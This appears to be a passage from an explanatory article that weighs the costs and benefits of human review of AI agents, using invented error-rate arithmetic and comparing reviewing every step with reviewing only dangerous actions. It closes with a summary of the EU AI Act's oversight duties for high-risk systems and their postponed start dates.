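Long tasks could make supervision more valuable, because small errors accumulate. If an agent takes 50 steps, gets each one right 99% of the time, and fails the task if any step is wrong, it succeeds in 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%, of its tasks. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong steps and never spoils a correct one would raise this to about 78%. But if she also spoils one in every 200 correct steps, the rate falls back to about 60.7%, and nearly all of the gain disappears. She is then 100 times as likely to correct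 a wrong step as to spoil a right one, which is barely above the threshold of 99 given earlier for an AI that is 99% accurate.

These numbers are invented, and real agents can sometimes detect and correct their own mistakes. But the example shows why asking a person to approve every step may achieve little. That person would have to make 50 decisions per task, nearly all of them approvals, and people tend to stop checking when they do this kind of work.

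Requiring approval only for dangerous actions, such as payments or deletions, could work better. Suppose all ten grave errors in the earlier cost example occur in a recognisable group of 500 of the 10,000 decisions. If a person reviews only those 500, and her costs and the ordinary errors she adds fall in proportion, the review costs 100 units and adds about five ordinary errors. If she still catches eight of the ten grave errors, the total cost is about 2,295 units, compared with 4,298 when she reviews everything. But the saving depends on knowing in advance which actions are dangerous, and an agent may cause serious harm through an action that looks routine.

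### What does EU law require?

For some uses of AI, the law will limit the choice between supervision and full automation. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and credit assessment, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

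These duties don't apply yet. An amending law has moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The Act doesn't specify what share of a system's errors an overseer must catch. A bank could therefore appoint a trained reviewer with full authority to override its credit system and still not know whether she prevents more harm than she causes.
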